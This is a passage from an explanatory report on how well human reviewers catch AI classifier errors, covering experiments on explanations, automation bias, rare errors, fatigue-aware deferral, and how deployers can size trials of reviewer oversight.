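| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| The AI's written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| An expert's written explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| The AI's probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

With the AI's own explanations, students followed more of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones. They were more accurate than the AI, which scored 60%. Agreeing with the AI more often can't produce both improvements, so the students must have gained some ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones, which the car buyers did not.

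The gain in accuracy was statistically significant compared with every other group. The gain in corrected errors is less certain. Students corrected 38 errors out of 80 instead of 22, all on the same four questions. Cohen and colleagues also report exactly the same test statistic for corrected errors as for accuracy, which may be a copying mistake. Even with the best explanations, students failed to correct more than half of the AI's errors.

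### What differed between the experiments

| Task | Participants | Explanation | Errors caught | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 457 clinicians | Heat map | No significant change | Three patients with a biased model |
| Car prices | 240 people who had bought or assessed used cars | Written | 40.0% to 37.7%, not significant | Wide margin of error |
| Income and grades | 320 members of the public | Written, in three styles | Apparently fewer | Exploratory analysis |
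| Visual puzzles | 27 students | Written or heat map | 33.7% before and after | Few people, explanation always last |
| Logic questions | 40 students in the two groups compared | Written | 27.5% to 47.5% | Four wrong answers |

The larger experiments found no improvement in catching errors. The one clear improvement came from a small study, so it may shrink when somebody repeats it. The tasks also differ in how easily people can use an explanation to check an answer, which could account for the mixed results. Professional expertise doesn't account for them, since students benefited from explanations and clinicians did not. Written language doesn't either, because written explanations of car prices and puzzles did not help people find errors.

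### Easier to check, or only easier to believe?

Fok and Weld argued in 2024 that explanations help mainly when people can use them to verify an answer. Vasconcelos and colleagues argued in 2023 that people often follow wrong advice because checking it takes too much work, so an explanation reduces over-reliance if it makes checking easier.

A simple calculation shows how this could work. A reviewer who weighs effort against benefit will check a prediction when

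w × d × B is greater than k.

Here w is the probability the reviewer assigns to the prediction being wrong, d is the chance that a check would reveal an error if there is one, B is the value of catching an error, and k is the effort of checking. Suppose a reviewer thinks 10% of predictions are wrong, expects a check to reveal 80% of errors, and would spend up to 20 minutes to be sure of catching an error. A check is then worth 0.1 × 0.8 × 20 = 1.6 minutes. If checking takes three minutes, the reviewer skips it. An explanation that points to the decisive sentence in a document might cut the time to one minute, which would make the check worthwhile.

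The same explanation could also make the prediction more convincing. If it lowers the reviewer's estimate of the error rate from 10% to 4%, a check is worth only about 0.6 minutes, so the reviewer skips even the one-minute check. A fluent explanation can therefore cancel the benefit of an easier check when people take it as evidence that the answer is correct.

The logic questions fit the idea about checking, because the question contains everything needed to judge the answer, and a reader can compare each step of the explanation with the text. The explanations of visual puzzles are harder to use, because students have to translate sentences back into shapes and positions. The car explanations described how the AI had reached its advice, but Mishra and colleagues point out that they added no evidence about the car. A buyer who found the reasoning sensible still did not know whether the price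 was fair.

The heat maps are a harder case for this account. A clinician could see at a glance that the model was using the collarbone, but not whether the patient had pneumonia, so the clinician still had to make the diagnosis to replace the prediction with a better one. Yet anyone who understood the warning could have avoided the harm by ignoring the AI and returning to an unaided accuracy of about 73%. Checking the model was easy, but it still didn't protect clinicians much. The account therefore needs another condition, that people recognise what they see as a reason to discard the prediction.

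None of the experiments measured how much effort checking took, so it is easy to call an explanation checkable afterwards just because it worked. In the logic study, students could also compare expert-written explanations with the text, but these helped less than the AI's own. The puzzle and logic studies used different AI models, so Cohen and colleagues can't say whether the task, the model or the quality of the explanations made the difference.

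Studies also give mixed support to the idea that people take reasons as evidence. Students became more confident after reading puzzle explanations that did not improve their answers, and car buyers trusted an agreement that meant nothing. But extremely persuasive explanations did not raise reliance the most, so persuasiveness does not seem to be what mattered. The doctors in the insulin study also seem to have responded to whether the reasons made sense. Reviewers may be less wary of a plausible explanation in neutral language than of one obviously written to persuade.

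If the benefit depends on how easily reviewers can check a model's reasons, readable models should help most when those reasons contradict something the reviewer already knows, as the asthma rule did. Researchers could test this by showing reviewers the same wrong prediction with either a plausible or an implausible reason and counting how many reject it. They could also include a third group that sees the prediction without a reason, since the result from Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggests that people who study a model's reasoning may pay less attention to the case.

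## What happens under time pressure, heavy caseloads and rare errors?

The people in those experiments judged at most a few dozen cases each, and the advice they saw was usually wrong on at least a quarter of them. A working radiologist or fraud analyst has a quota and interruptions, and a good classifier may be wrong on only a few percent of cases. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) mentions a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in one day, more than three times the typical 50.

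Feedback at work also comes late or not at all. A bank may not learn that a payment it approved was fraudulent until weeks later, and it may never learn whether a payment an analyst blocked was genuine. Reviewers may also worry about blame, because they can point to the score if they wrongly follow it but have to defend the decision alone if they wrongly override it.

Pay can influence whether people look at an explanation. Infobae's *Los empleados no están cuestionando lo suficiente los consejos de la IA* (2026) describes an experiment by Alex Chan of Harvard Business School, in which participants acted as loan officers and reviewed real applications for $10,000 loans. They could see why the AI rated one applicant riskier than another, but they often chose not to, even though the explanation might have revealed that race or gender affected the rating. They skipped explanations more often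 when their bonuses depended on repayment. An operator that counts explanations as a safeguard therefore needs to know how often its reviewers read them.

### Fraud analysts with and without explanations

In *How Can I Choose an Explainer?* (2021), Sérgio Jesus and colleagues tested explanations on three professional fraud analysts, with real transactions and a classifier already in use. The analysts decided whether transactions were fraudulent, first from the transaction data alone, then with the classifier's score as well, and finally with the score and an explanation from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter. TreeInterpreter follows a case through the classifier's decision trees and credits each feature with the changes in the prediction at the branches that use it.

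The analysts were most accurate, and slowest, when they saw only the data. Adding the score made them faster but less accurate. All three kinds of explanation recovered some of the lost accuracy, but none recovered all of it. A company that only compared the score with and without explanations would have concluded that explanations work, although its analysts would have been more accurate without any AI.

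When there is a backlog, an analyst who takes a fifth less time per case can review a quarter more cases, and so might prevent more fraud overall despite being less accurate. But the stages always came in the same order, so fatigue or practice could explain some of the differences between them.

Kasun Amarasinghe and colleagues, including several of the original researchers, repeated the test in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022). They changed parts of the design that did not match how analysts would use the system. For example, they scored decisions by the money at stake. Under a plain accuracy score, approving a fraudulent $2,000 payment counts the same as blocking a genuine $20 one, so an explanation could raise accuracy on small payments while the company lost more money.

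With the more realistic design, the researchers found no evidence that any of the three methods helped analysts more than the score alone. In the earlier experiment, explanations had been better than a bare score. Neither experiment had enough analysts to rule out a modest effect, so the second doesn't prove that explanations are useless for this work. But the apparent benefit depended on how the researchers set up the task and measured success.

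### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

When somebody in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, reports suspected child abuse or neglect, a call worker decides whether the county should investigate. Since 2016, workers have seen a score from 1 to 20, calculated from county records, estimating the risk that the county will later have to remove the child from home. For a time, a technical fault made the system miscalculate some of its inputs, so workers sometimes saw a different score from the one the model should have produced.

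In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova compared the scores that workers saw with the correct ones. Workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Their decisions had changed when the county introduced the tool, so they were not simply ignoring it.

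The tool displayed only a score, so explanations can't account for this result. The workers had heard the caller's allegation, which the model did not use, and they could look up the family's records themselves. If a caller described a serious injury and the screen showed a low score, the worker had a reason to distrust the score without knowing anything about the model.

Anna Kawakami and colleagues, who observed and interviewed the county's workers for a 2022 study, also found that how much workers relied on the tool depended on their knowledge of a family's circumstances, their beliefs about what the tool could and couldn't do, and pressure from the organisation over how they used it.

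Having other information doesn't always protect people from a model's mistakes. In the heat-map experiment, clinicians had the patient's symptoms, test results and X-ray, yet a biased model still made them less accurate. They used that model only three times, however, while call workers used theirs every day and had a chance to learn what a normal score looked like.

The Allegheny study used records of real decisions, so it can't show which information led a worker to override a particular score. It also treats the corrected score as right, though that score could still have been wrong about the child. But it is the best evidence here that people can catch a classifier's mistakes during ordinary work, which they did by checking the score against facts the classifier lacked.

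### Wrong suggestions and too little time

Radiologists reading mammograms have less to check a suggestion against, because they and the classifier look at the same image. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested how much wrong suggestions sway them. Automation bias is over-reliance on an automated system. The 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and rated each on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. With each one, they saw a rating that supposedly came from an AI. These ratings were correct for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

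| Readers | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Readers' experience mattered little when the suggestion was right but a lot when it was wrong. Even the very experienced readers misrated more than half of the mammograms with wrong suggestions. The percentages don't separate mistakes caused by the suggestions from those the readers would have made anyway. Readers may also have learned to trust the system because the first ten suggestions were correct, but they would learn the same from a good classifier in a real clinic.

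In a 2024 experiment, Emely Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, with and without AI advice and sometimes under time pressure. The advice improved their estimates overall. The researchers also found an automation bias rate of 7%, where automation bias meant abandoning a correct first estimate after seeing wrong advice. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting mistakes worse.

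Siddharth Swaroop and colleagues (2024) gave people logic puzzles with several kinds of AI help and found that time pressure changed which kind was most useful. People's tendency to over-rely on the AI also predicted how they used each kind. A design that works for careful readers without a deadline may therefore not work in a busy clinic, and may not suit everyone who works there.

An operator who can't give reviewers more time overall can still give them more time on selected cases. Charvi Rastogi and colleagues (2022) found that people moved further away from an AI's suggestion when they had longer to think. They then gave people more time on predictions where the AI had low confidence, and explained why. This improved decisions when the AI had low confidence and was wrong. Like routing by confidence, this rule gives no extra time to cases where the AI is confident but wrong.

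### Written reasons for rejecting good proposals

Jacqueline Lane, Léonard Boussioux and others tested language-model explanations on real screening work in a field experiment at MIT Solve, which runs competitions for projects with a social purpose. They have published several versions of the study. In *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, Wright (2026) reported that the explanations led evaluators to reject promising proposals.

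In *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), 72 experts and 156 community volunteers screened 48 proposals submitted to a 2024 challenge on health equity. They decided whether each proposal met a minimum standard, using objective criteria they could check and subjective criteria that called for an opinion. GPT-4 recommended passing or failing each proposal and named the criteria that a failing proposal did not meet. The researchers randomly assigned screeners to two of three conditions: no AI, the recommendation alone, and the recommendation with written reasons.

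Screeners were 9 percentage points more likely to reject a proposal with AI. Written reasons made no difference when the model rejected a proposal on objective criteria. On subjective criteria, where screeners had no facts to check, they followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often when it included reasons. This held for both experts and volunteers.

GPT-4 generated the reasons the same way as the recommendation, as text that plausibly fit the case. They did not explain how the model worked, and they might have had little to do with what produced the recommendation.

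The researchers also tracked mouse clicks. When the model failed a proposal on objective criteria, screeners who clicked more on its recommendation were more likely to override it, especially when they could read the reasons. Reading closely may have helped them catch the model's mistakes, but screeners who already disagreed may also have clicked more to find a justification.

A later version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), reports 3,002 decisions. Screeners did better with AI than without it, but those who saw reasons did no better than those who saw only the recommendation. The researchers warned that reasons "may increase rejection of high-potential unconventional solutions". The latest version, which Wright quotes, makes the stronger claim that recommendations improved decisions only when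 given without reasons, because screeners who saw reasons rejected substantially more proposals that an expert panel would have advanced.

Showing screeners the model's reasons probably led them to pass fewer weak proposals but reject more good ones. According to Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, screeners agreed with the model on about 75% of decisions whether or not they saw reasons, compared with 54% without AI. If reasons made them agree more with rejections but left overall agreement about the same, they must have agreed slightly less with recommendations to pass. Okoone also reports that fewer weak proposals got through. An organisation that mainly wants to keep out bad cases might accept this trade-off, but one looking for unusual ideas would not.

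In this experiment, a "good" proposal means one that four experts wanted to advance, and nobody knows which proposals would have succeeded. The experiment also didn't compare heavy with light workloads, so it can't show that haste made people defer to the reasons. Convincing text doesn't always change decisions. Marusich and colleagues cite a study in which most people found written versions of SHAP explanations more convincing than the originals and understood the model better, but they didn't agree with it more often.

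### Why people miss rare errors

Reviewers can miss a larger share of errors just because errors are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed this for visual search in 2005. People looking for a particular kind of object in cluttered images missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. In 2013, Karla Evans and colleagues found the same pattern among radiologists. The researchers slipped mammograms with known results into a clinic's normal work, where cancer is rare, and radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When radiologists read the same images in a test where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

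People who seldom find anything stop searching sooner. They also demand stronger evidence before they report a target, and this can be reasonable, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose that examining a case gives a reviewer some level of suspicion about the classifier's prediction. For right predictions, suspicion averages 0, for wrong ones it averages 2, and in both groups it follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A reviewer who wants to make as few mistakes as possible should override a prediction when suspicion exceeds

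1 + ½ × ln(share of predictions that are right / share that are wrong).

| Share of predictions that are wrong | Suspicion needed to override | Errors missed | Right predictions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.42 | 28% | 7.7% |
| 3% | 2.74 | 77% | 0.3% |
| 3%, with a missed error counting ten times as much | 1.59 | 34% | 5.6% |

The reviewer is equally good at telling right predictions from wrong ones in all three rows. When errors become rare, most suspicious-looking predictions are right, so overriding them usually creates a mistake. The last row shows a partial remedy. If a missed error is ten times as harmful as a needless override, the reviewer should override much more readily. An organisation that punishes needless overrides makes people less willing to do this.

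Rare errors also make careful checking less rewarding. In the earlier example, a reviewer who thought 10% of predictions were wrong would spend up to 1.6 minutes checking each one. If they thought 1% were wrong, they would spend at most about ten seconds.

The experiments on explanations and over-reliance probably overstate how many errors reviewers would catch at work, because their participants saw wrong advice so often. Routing the least confident cases to reviewers reduces this gap by making errors more common among the cases they see. In the example of 10,000 cases, the classifier is wrong on 30% of the thousand with the lowest confidence, about the same share as in many experiments. If reviewers also had to approve the other 9,000, only 2.2% of those would contain errors. If an interpretability method can pick out a small group of those 9,000 in which errors are common, reviewers might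 catch more of the errors even without seeing an explanation.

Reviewers can do worse with a better classifier. HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* describes *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a field experiment in which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua found that professional recruiters with a high-quality AI put in less effort and assessed applicants less accurately than those with a weaker one.

### Sharing out limited reviewer time

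Learning to defer, in its basic form, sends a case to a person whenever the person is more likely to be right than the classifier, regardless of how many cases that person already has. Jean Alves and colleagues addressed this in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024), using fraud detection as their example. Their method estimates how likely each analyst is to err on each case, then assigns a whole batch at once to minimize the expected cost of errors without exceeding any analyst's workload limit.

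This method also needs less data than many others, because it can learn from records in which only one analyst decided each case. It lowered the cost of errors by an average of 8.4% compared with the alternatives, though the nine analysts in each test were simulated.

Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, prove that the best way to share out limited time has a simple form. Each decision-maker, human or AI, has a price λ, and a case goes to whoever has the highest value of

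probability of being right − λ.

Suppose we subtract a penalty from each doctor's chance of being right, 0.20 for a senior doctor and 0.05 for a junior one. On a routine case, the senior would be right 95% of the time and the junior 85%. That leaves 0.75 and 0.80, so the junior gets the case. On a difficult case, the senior would be right 90% of the time and the junior 65%. That leaves 0.70 and 0.60, so the senior gets it.

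Wu and colleagues' system doesn't need the penalties for overuse to be set in advance. It keeps a running count for each decision-maker, which rises when that person gets more than their planned share of cases and falls when they get less. The penalty for assigning someone a case is proportional to their count, so an overused reviewer becomes less likely to be chosen until the workload evens out. The system also updates its estimates of accuracy as it goes, but the main version assumes that the right answer is available immediately after each decision, which seldom happens with fraud or cancer.

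### When each deferral delays other cases

A system can send the planned share of cases for review over a month and still leave 40 waiting on a Monday morning. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) include waiting time in the decision to defer a case. Their system uses the number of cases in the queue and a language model's confidence in its answer. It defers when the expected loss from letting the answer stand is greater than the combined loss from a review and the extra waiting.

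In a simplified example, an error carries a penalty of 10 and a review carries a penalty of 1. Each review takes ten minutes, and every ten minutes that a case waits or is under review adds a penalty of 0.1. If b cases are already in the queue and no more arrive, the total penalty for deferring another is 1 + 0.1 × (b + 1).

| Cases already in the queue | Cost of deferring one more | Defer if the chance of an error is above |
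|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 11% |
| 20 | 3.1 | 31% |
| 40 | 5.1 | 51% |

If more cases are coming, the threshold should be even higher, because the deferred case will delay some of them too. A fixed confidence threshold would send a case with a 20% chance of error to review whether the reviewer was idle or had 40 cases waiting.

The system also has to learn how often its answers are right at each level of confidence, and it learns this only from cases that people have finished reviewing. Suppose the first two high-confidence answers reviewed are both correct. If the system took this to mean 100% accuracy, it would stop sending such answers for review, and people might never find out that a tenth of them are wrong. Saketos and colleagues avoid this by using a cautious estimate, the lowest accuracy still reasonably consistent with the results so far. This sends more cases to people at first and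 fewer as evidence builds up.

They tested the method on mathematics and medical questions answered by Qwen language models. Allowing for the queue mattered only when the expert reviewers could not keep up, and then it was essential. But they assumed that reviewers are always right, however long the queue is.

### Allowing for tired reviewers

Zhang and colleagues drop the assumption that reviewers are equally accurate all day. Their method, FALCON, counts the cases a reviewer has decided in the current session, ρ, and treats accuracy as a curve that depends on it. Accuracy rises from a starting level to a peak while the reviewer warms up. After the peak, it follows

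base + (peak − base) / (1 + e^(k × (ρ − m))),

where base is the lowest level it can reach, m is the number of cases at which the decline is fastest, and k sets how sharp the decline is. With one of the paper's example settings and a session of 200 cases, accuracy starts at 90% and reaches almost 100% after ten cases. It is still about 98% after 50, but falls to 85% after 75 and 72% after 100.

Only cases sent to the reviewer add to the count, so each deferral slightly changes how well the reviewer will do on later cases. It may be better to let the classifier decide a moderately hard case and keep the reviewer fresh for a harder one. FALCON is trained to make these choices by reinforcement learning, using thousands of simulated sessions and a reward for each correct decision. Penalties keep the number of deferrals within the operator's limits.

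Zhang and colleagues compared it with four existing methods on four sets of images, using the average accuracy across all levels of coverage.

| Images | FALCON | Best of the other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 74.0% | 71.0% |
| Colon tissue | 84.1% | 83.2% |
| Photographs labelled by emotion | 64.4% | 63.3% |
| Mouse bone | 86.1% | 84.6% |

On the everyday objects, the advantage was 4.2 percentage points when simulated reviewers tired quickly (71.7% against 67.5%) and 2.4 points when they stayed accurate (79.7% against 77.3%). FALCON had not trained on these reviewers' patterns of fatigue.

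All the reviewers in these tests were simulated. The only human data come from a 1997 study of radiologists reading mammograms on film. The share of cases they correctly recalled for further tests fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings, with no warm-up. Zhang and colleagues gave their simulated reviewers the same pattern of decline on the colon images, and FALCON again did better than the other methods. The mammogram data support the general shape of the curve, but these tests don't show that routing with FALCON would help a tired radiologist.

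The simulation also ignores how hard each case is, which matters for routing. A simulated reviewer's chance of a mistake depends only on how many cases they have already decided, so a blurred image is no harder than a clear one. In the Serengeti experiment, people did much worse on the photographs that confused the classifier. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that harder cases should also tire people more, so a reviewer who receives only the classifier's difficult cases would get worse faster than the curve predicts.

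## What helps reviewers more, and how can a deployer test it?

An operator who can't shorten the queue can still change what reviewers see and when. Researchers have tried asking people to decide before seeing the prediction, teaching them where the model tends to fail, telling them afterwards whether they were right, and giving them the underlying evidence as well as the model's explanation.

### Deciding before seeing the prediction

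People who see a prediction first may never form a view of their own to compare it with. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three designs meant to make people think before they accept a suggestion. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and then choose a replacement for it with a similar flavour. A simulated AI chose the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the questions.

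Some participants worked without AI. Others saw the AI's suggestion and its explanation at once. In the three "forcing" designs, people gave their own answer before seeing the suggestion and could then change it, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click a button to see it. The table shows how often people identified the right ingredient.

| | No AI | Suggestion and explanation at once | Forcing designs |
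|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Forcing lowered the share of wrong suggestions that people followed from 64% to 48%, but they still did far worse on those questions than people without AI. The three designs didn't differ significantly from one another, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer answering first over a 30-second wait.

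Forcing hardly changed overall accuracy, so people must have lost about as many correct answers when the AI was right as they gained when it was wrong. The averages imply that accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right. If those rates held elsewhere, forcing would lower overall accuracy whenever the AI was wrong in fewer than about one case in five. It might still be worthwhile if missing an error is much worse than rejecting a right answer.

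Answering before seeing the prediction also uses up most of the time that the prediction could save. People may not choose the design that protects them, since participants who liked and trusted a system more did worse when it was wrong. An operator who chose a design by surveying staff could easily choose a bad one.

Buçinca and colleagues report that forcing helped people who enjoy demanding thought more than it helped others. On questions the AI got wrong, those people improved from 2% to 11% for complete answers, while the others improved from 3% to 6%. For the ingredient alone, the two groups gained almost equally (8% to 29%, and 9% to 26%), so the inequality may be smaller than their conclusion suggests.

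### Teaching reviewers where the model fails

A reviewer who knows that a model often misses traffic lights on empty roads at night can watch for that mistake without reading an explanation of every prediction. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) built a system that finds such weaknesses and turns them into lessons.

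The system needs a set of cases with known answers, along with the model's predictions, people's unaided answers, and a record of whether people used the model's answer when they had it. It represents each case as a point, so that similar cases lie close together, and searches for regions where people's habit of using or ignoring the model loses them the most correct answers. A language model then describes each region in words. To sharpen the wording, the system looks for cases outside the region that seem to fit the description and cases inside that don't, and has the language model rewrite it. In one example, the first description of a region mentioned highways at night, and the revised one added that the roads were nearly empty.

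Each lesson starts with a case from one region. The learner answers it and finds out whether they and the model were right. The learner then reads the region's description, sees how accurate people and the model are there, and browses more examples. Learners repeat the lessons they got wrong.

In the main experiment, people looked for traffic lights in blurred photographs taken from cars. Each group had about 50 people, and each person judged 20 photographs per condition.

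| | Accuracy | Seconds per photograph |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | – |
| People alone | 78.5% | 5.4 |
| People with AI | 77.2% | 7.8 |
| People with AI, after lessons | 82.6%* | 5.9 |
| People with AI, after lessons, with reminders on screen | 79.9% | 7.6 |
| People with AI, after simpler lessons | 80.4% | 6.8 |

The asterisk marks the only significant difference from people with AI and no lessons (p = 0.042 after correction for several tests). People who had taken the lessons were more accurate than people alone or the AI alone, which is rare in experiments with explanations. They were faster than people who had AI but no lessons. The comparison was fairly demanding, because even people without lessons had read a card listing the model's accuracy on several kinds of photograph, such as 62% on those with one to four traffic lights.

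It is less clear that the descriptions produced the gain. In the simpler lessons, people practised on cases from regions found by another method and got feedback but no descriptions. Mozannar and colleagues point out that these lessons didn't raise accuracy significantly. But the two kinds of lesson were only 2.2 points apart, which could easily be chance, so practice with feedback might account for much of the improvement. The researchers also didn't report accuracy separately for right and wrong predictions, so people may have improved by accepting more of the right ones.

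The lessons made no difference in a second task, where people answered exam questions with help from the language model GPT-3.5. Accuracy was 75.0% without lessons and 74.4% with them. People working alone scored 52.8%, so they had little chance of correcting the model, and its written explanations often indicated uncertainty already.

This method is the closest of the four to the original argument for interpretability, because it gives reviewers a written description of where the model will fail. But it finds those failures from a record of mistakes, without looking inside the model. Interpretability could help where no such record exists. For example, it would have been useful to teach doctors about the asthma term in the pneumonia model before it caused any deaths.

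*Knowing (Not) to Know* tested whether seeing a general explanation of an AI beforehand helps people decide which cases to hand to it. In two experiments, 149 German estate agents estimated apartment prices, and 200 finance and insurance professionals predicted whether people would repay loans. Before starting, a randomly chosen half saw SHAP plots of how each feature generally affected the AI's predictions. For each case, participants then chose whether to answer themselves or hand the case to the AI without seeing its answer. Those who had seen the plots judged their own ability more accurately, handed over more cases and chose them better. The effect appeared mainly when the AI's reasoning differed from their own, and this difference made them less overconfident. A general explanation can help people decide when to leave a case to the AI, but the experiments didn't test whether it helps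 them reject a wrong prediction that they can see.

### Telling reviewers whether they were right

People can't easily learn when to distrust a model if they never find out when it was wrong. In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human-AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 studies in the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues and found that only ten gave participants the right answer after each case. A typical study gave people 30 cases in one session, with no practice and no feedback.

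The table shows the standardised difference in performance between people working with AI and either people alone or AI alone, whichever did better. A positive number indicates complementarity. The ranges are 95% credible intervals.

| | No feedback | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| Studies with explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

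Among studies that gave people explanations, those that also gave feedback had better results, by an estimated 0.60 (0 to 0.94). In studies without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help only when people can use feedback to learn how reliable the AI is.

These data can't show whether that's true. None of the studies randomly assigned feedback, so the ones that gave it may have differed in other ways, such as having easier tasks or more motivated participants. The effect kept the same direction when the researchers adjusted for other differences between the studies, but ten studies are too few to adjust for much. The experiment on incomes and student grades is also evidence against the idea, since participants got feedback after every decision and explanations still didn't measurably improve their accuracy.

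When outcomes arrive late or never, as often happens with fraud, an operator could have reviewers practise on old cases whose outcomes are known. The traffic-light lessons also worked this way. With loans, though, the practice cases would include only accepted applicants, because the lender doesn't know whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

### Showing the evidence

A source document may let reviewers check whether a model's answer is right, whereas a rationale explains why the model reached it. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) put both on the same screen. They asked 208 people to judge an AI's verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking websites. For each claim, participants could open the two documents the AI had based its verdict on, and then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. The verdict was wrong on half the claims.

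The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three kinds of explanation.

| Explanation | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used |
|---|---|---|
| None (verdict and certainty restated) | 72.8% | 35.5% |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Reasons for the AI's certainty or doubt | 71.4% | 32.1% |

None of the differences between the groups was statistically significant. Participants said they used the documents in 68% of their decisions, more than anything else on the screen. In earlier research, people followed links to sources only about a quarter of the time, so putting the text one click away in the same window may make people much more likely to use it.

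Explanations partly replaced reading the documents. Of the participants without an explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% to 57% of those with one. The groups with explanations didn't use significantly more wrong verdicts, but a difference of several points could have gone undetected. People who trusted the AI more also relied less on the documents, so the reviewers who most need the evidence may not read it.

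The experiment doesn't show that evidence reduces over-reliance, because every participant had the documents and there was no group without them for comparison. The option to do more research also made it easy to reject a verdict without knowing the right answer. In practice, choosing that option creates work for somebody, including on the 27% of right verdicts that participants didn't use.

Reading takes time too, and the session of eight claims and questionnaires lasted half an hour on average. A content moderator with hundreds of posts to review couldn't work at that pace. In some jobs, such as reading mammograms, there may be little evidence to add beyond the patient's earlier scans.

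### A trial with three groups

Most participants in these experiments were recruited online and did unfamiliar tasks for a short time, so a deployer can't assume that the results will apply to its own staff. It can find out by randomly assigning its reviewers to work without AI, with the prediction alone, or with the prediction and an explanation. To test an alternative to explanations, it can add a fourth group or replace the explanation group.

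Without the first group, the deployer could miss that its reviewers do better without AI, as the fraud analysts did in their first experiment. All groups should decide the same mix of cases, under the time limits and interruptions of ordinary work.

The deployer should count overrides of right and wrong predictions separately and use the group without AI as the baseline for errors that people would make anyway. It should also record decision time, since an explanation that adds a minute to every case takes time that reviewers could spend on other cases.

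Counting all errors equally can make explanations seem helpful when they increase harm. Suppose a classifier misses 60 cancers and raises 240 false alarms in the reviewed cases. With predictions alone, reviewers correct 40 of the missed cancers and 160 of the false alarms. With explanations, they correct 35 and 175, so the total rises from 200 to 210. But if a missed cancer does 10 units of harm and a false alarm does 1, the harm from uncorrected errors rises from 280 to 315 units.

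### How many mistakes the trial needs

Suppose that reviewers correct 40% of wrong predictions without explanations, and the deployer wants to detect a rise to 50%. Under the usual convention, it accepts a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none and wants an 80% chance of finding a real one. The number of wrong predictions needed in each group is about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 − 0.4)²,

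or 385. The two figures in the first bracket come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. To detect a rise to only 45%, the deployer would need about 1,530 wrong predictions per group. The study of logic questions, which had the most encouraging result for explanations, had 80.

The number of cases then depends on how often the classifier is wrong. The last two rows use the error rates from the earlier example of 10,000 cases.

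| Cases in the trial | Share of predictions that are wrong | Cases per group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cases | 5% | 7,700 |
| Test set with extra errors | 25% | 1,540 |
| Least confident tenth | 30% | about 1,280 |
| All other cases | 2.2% | about 17,300 |

If reviewers see only the cases the classifier is least sure about, the deployer may be able to run the trial on real work without adding known mistakes. Testing whether reviewers catch mistakes the classifier makes with high confidence takes far more cases, and adding known mistakes helps most there.

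These numbers treat every decision as independent, but some reviewers catch more errors than others. To allow for this, the deployer multiplies the 385 by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where m is the number of wrong predictions each reviewer sees and ρ is the share of the variation that comes from lasting differences between reviewers. If m is 20 and ρ is 0.05, the multiplier is 1.95. Each group then needs about 750 wrong predictions and 38 reviewers. At a 5% error rate, each reviewer would have to decide 400 cases, for a total of about 15,000 per group.

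Giving each reviewer more cases only partly makes up for having fewer reviewers. If each sees 40 wrong predictions instead of 20, the number of reviewers needed falls only from 38 to 29. With fewer than 20 reviewers per group, no number of cases is enough.

Few hospital departments have 60 radiologists to divide among three groups. A smaller department could have each radiologist work under all three conditions, in random order and on different cases, so that lasting differences between people cancel out. But a radiologist who learns from the explanations that the model misreads portable X-rays will still know it when working without them, which would make the explanations look less useful than they are. Lessons about the model's weaknesses also carry over, so testing them requires separate groups.

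The mistakes also need to vary. If 38 reviewers all see the same 20, the trial has 760 decisions but only 20 mistakes, and the result may not hold for other mistakes. The deployer should spread many different mistakes among the reviewers and use an analysis that accounts for differences between cases as well as between people.

### Planting errors in live work

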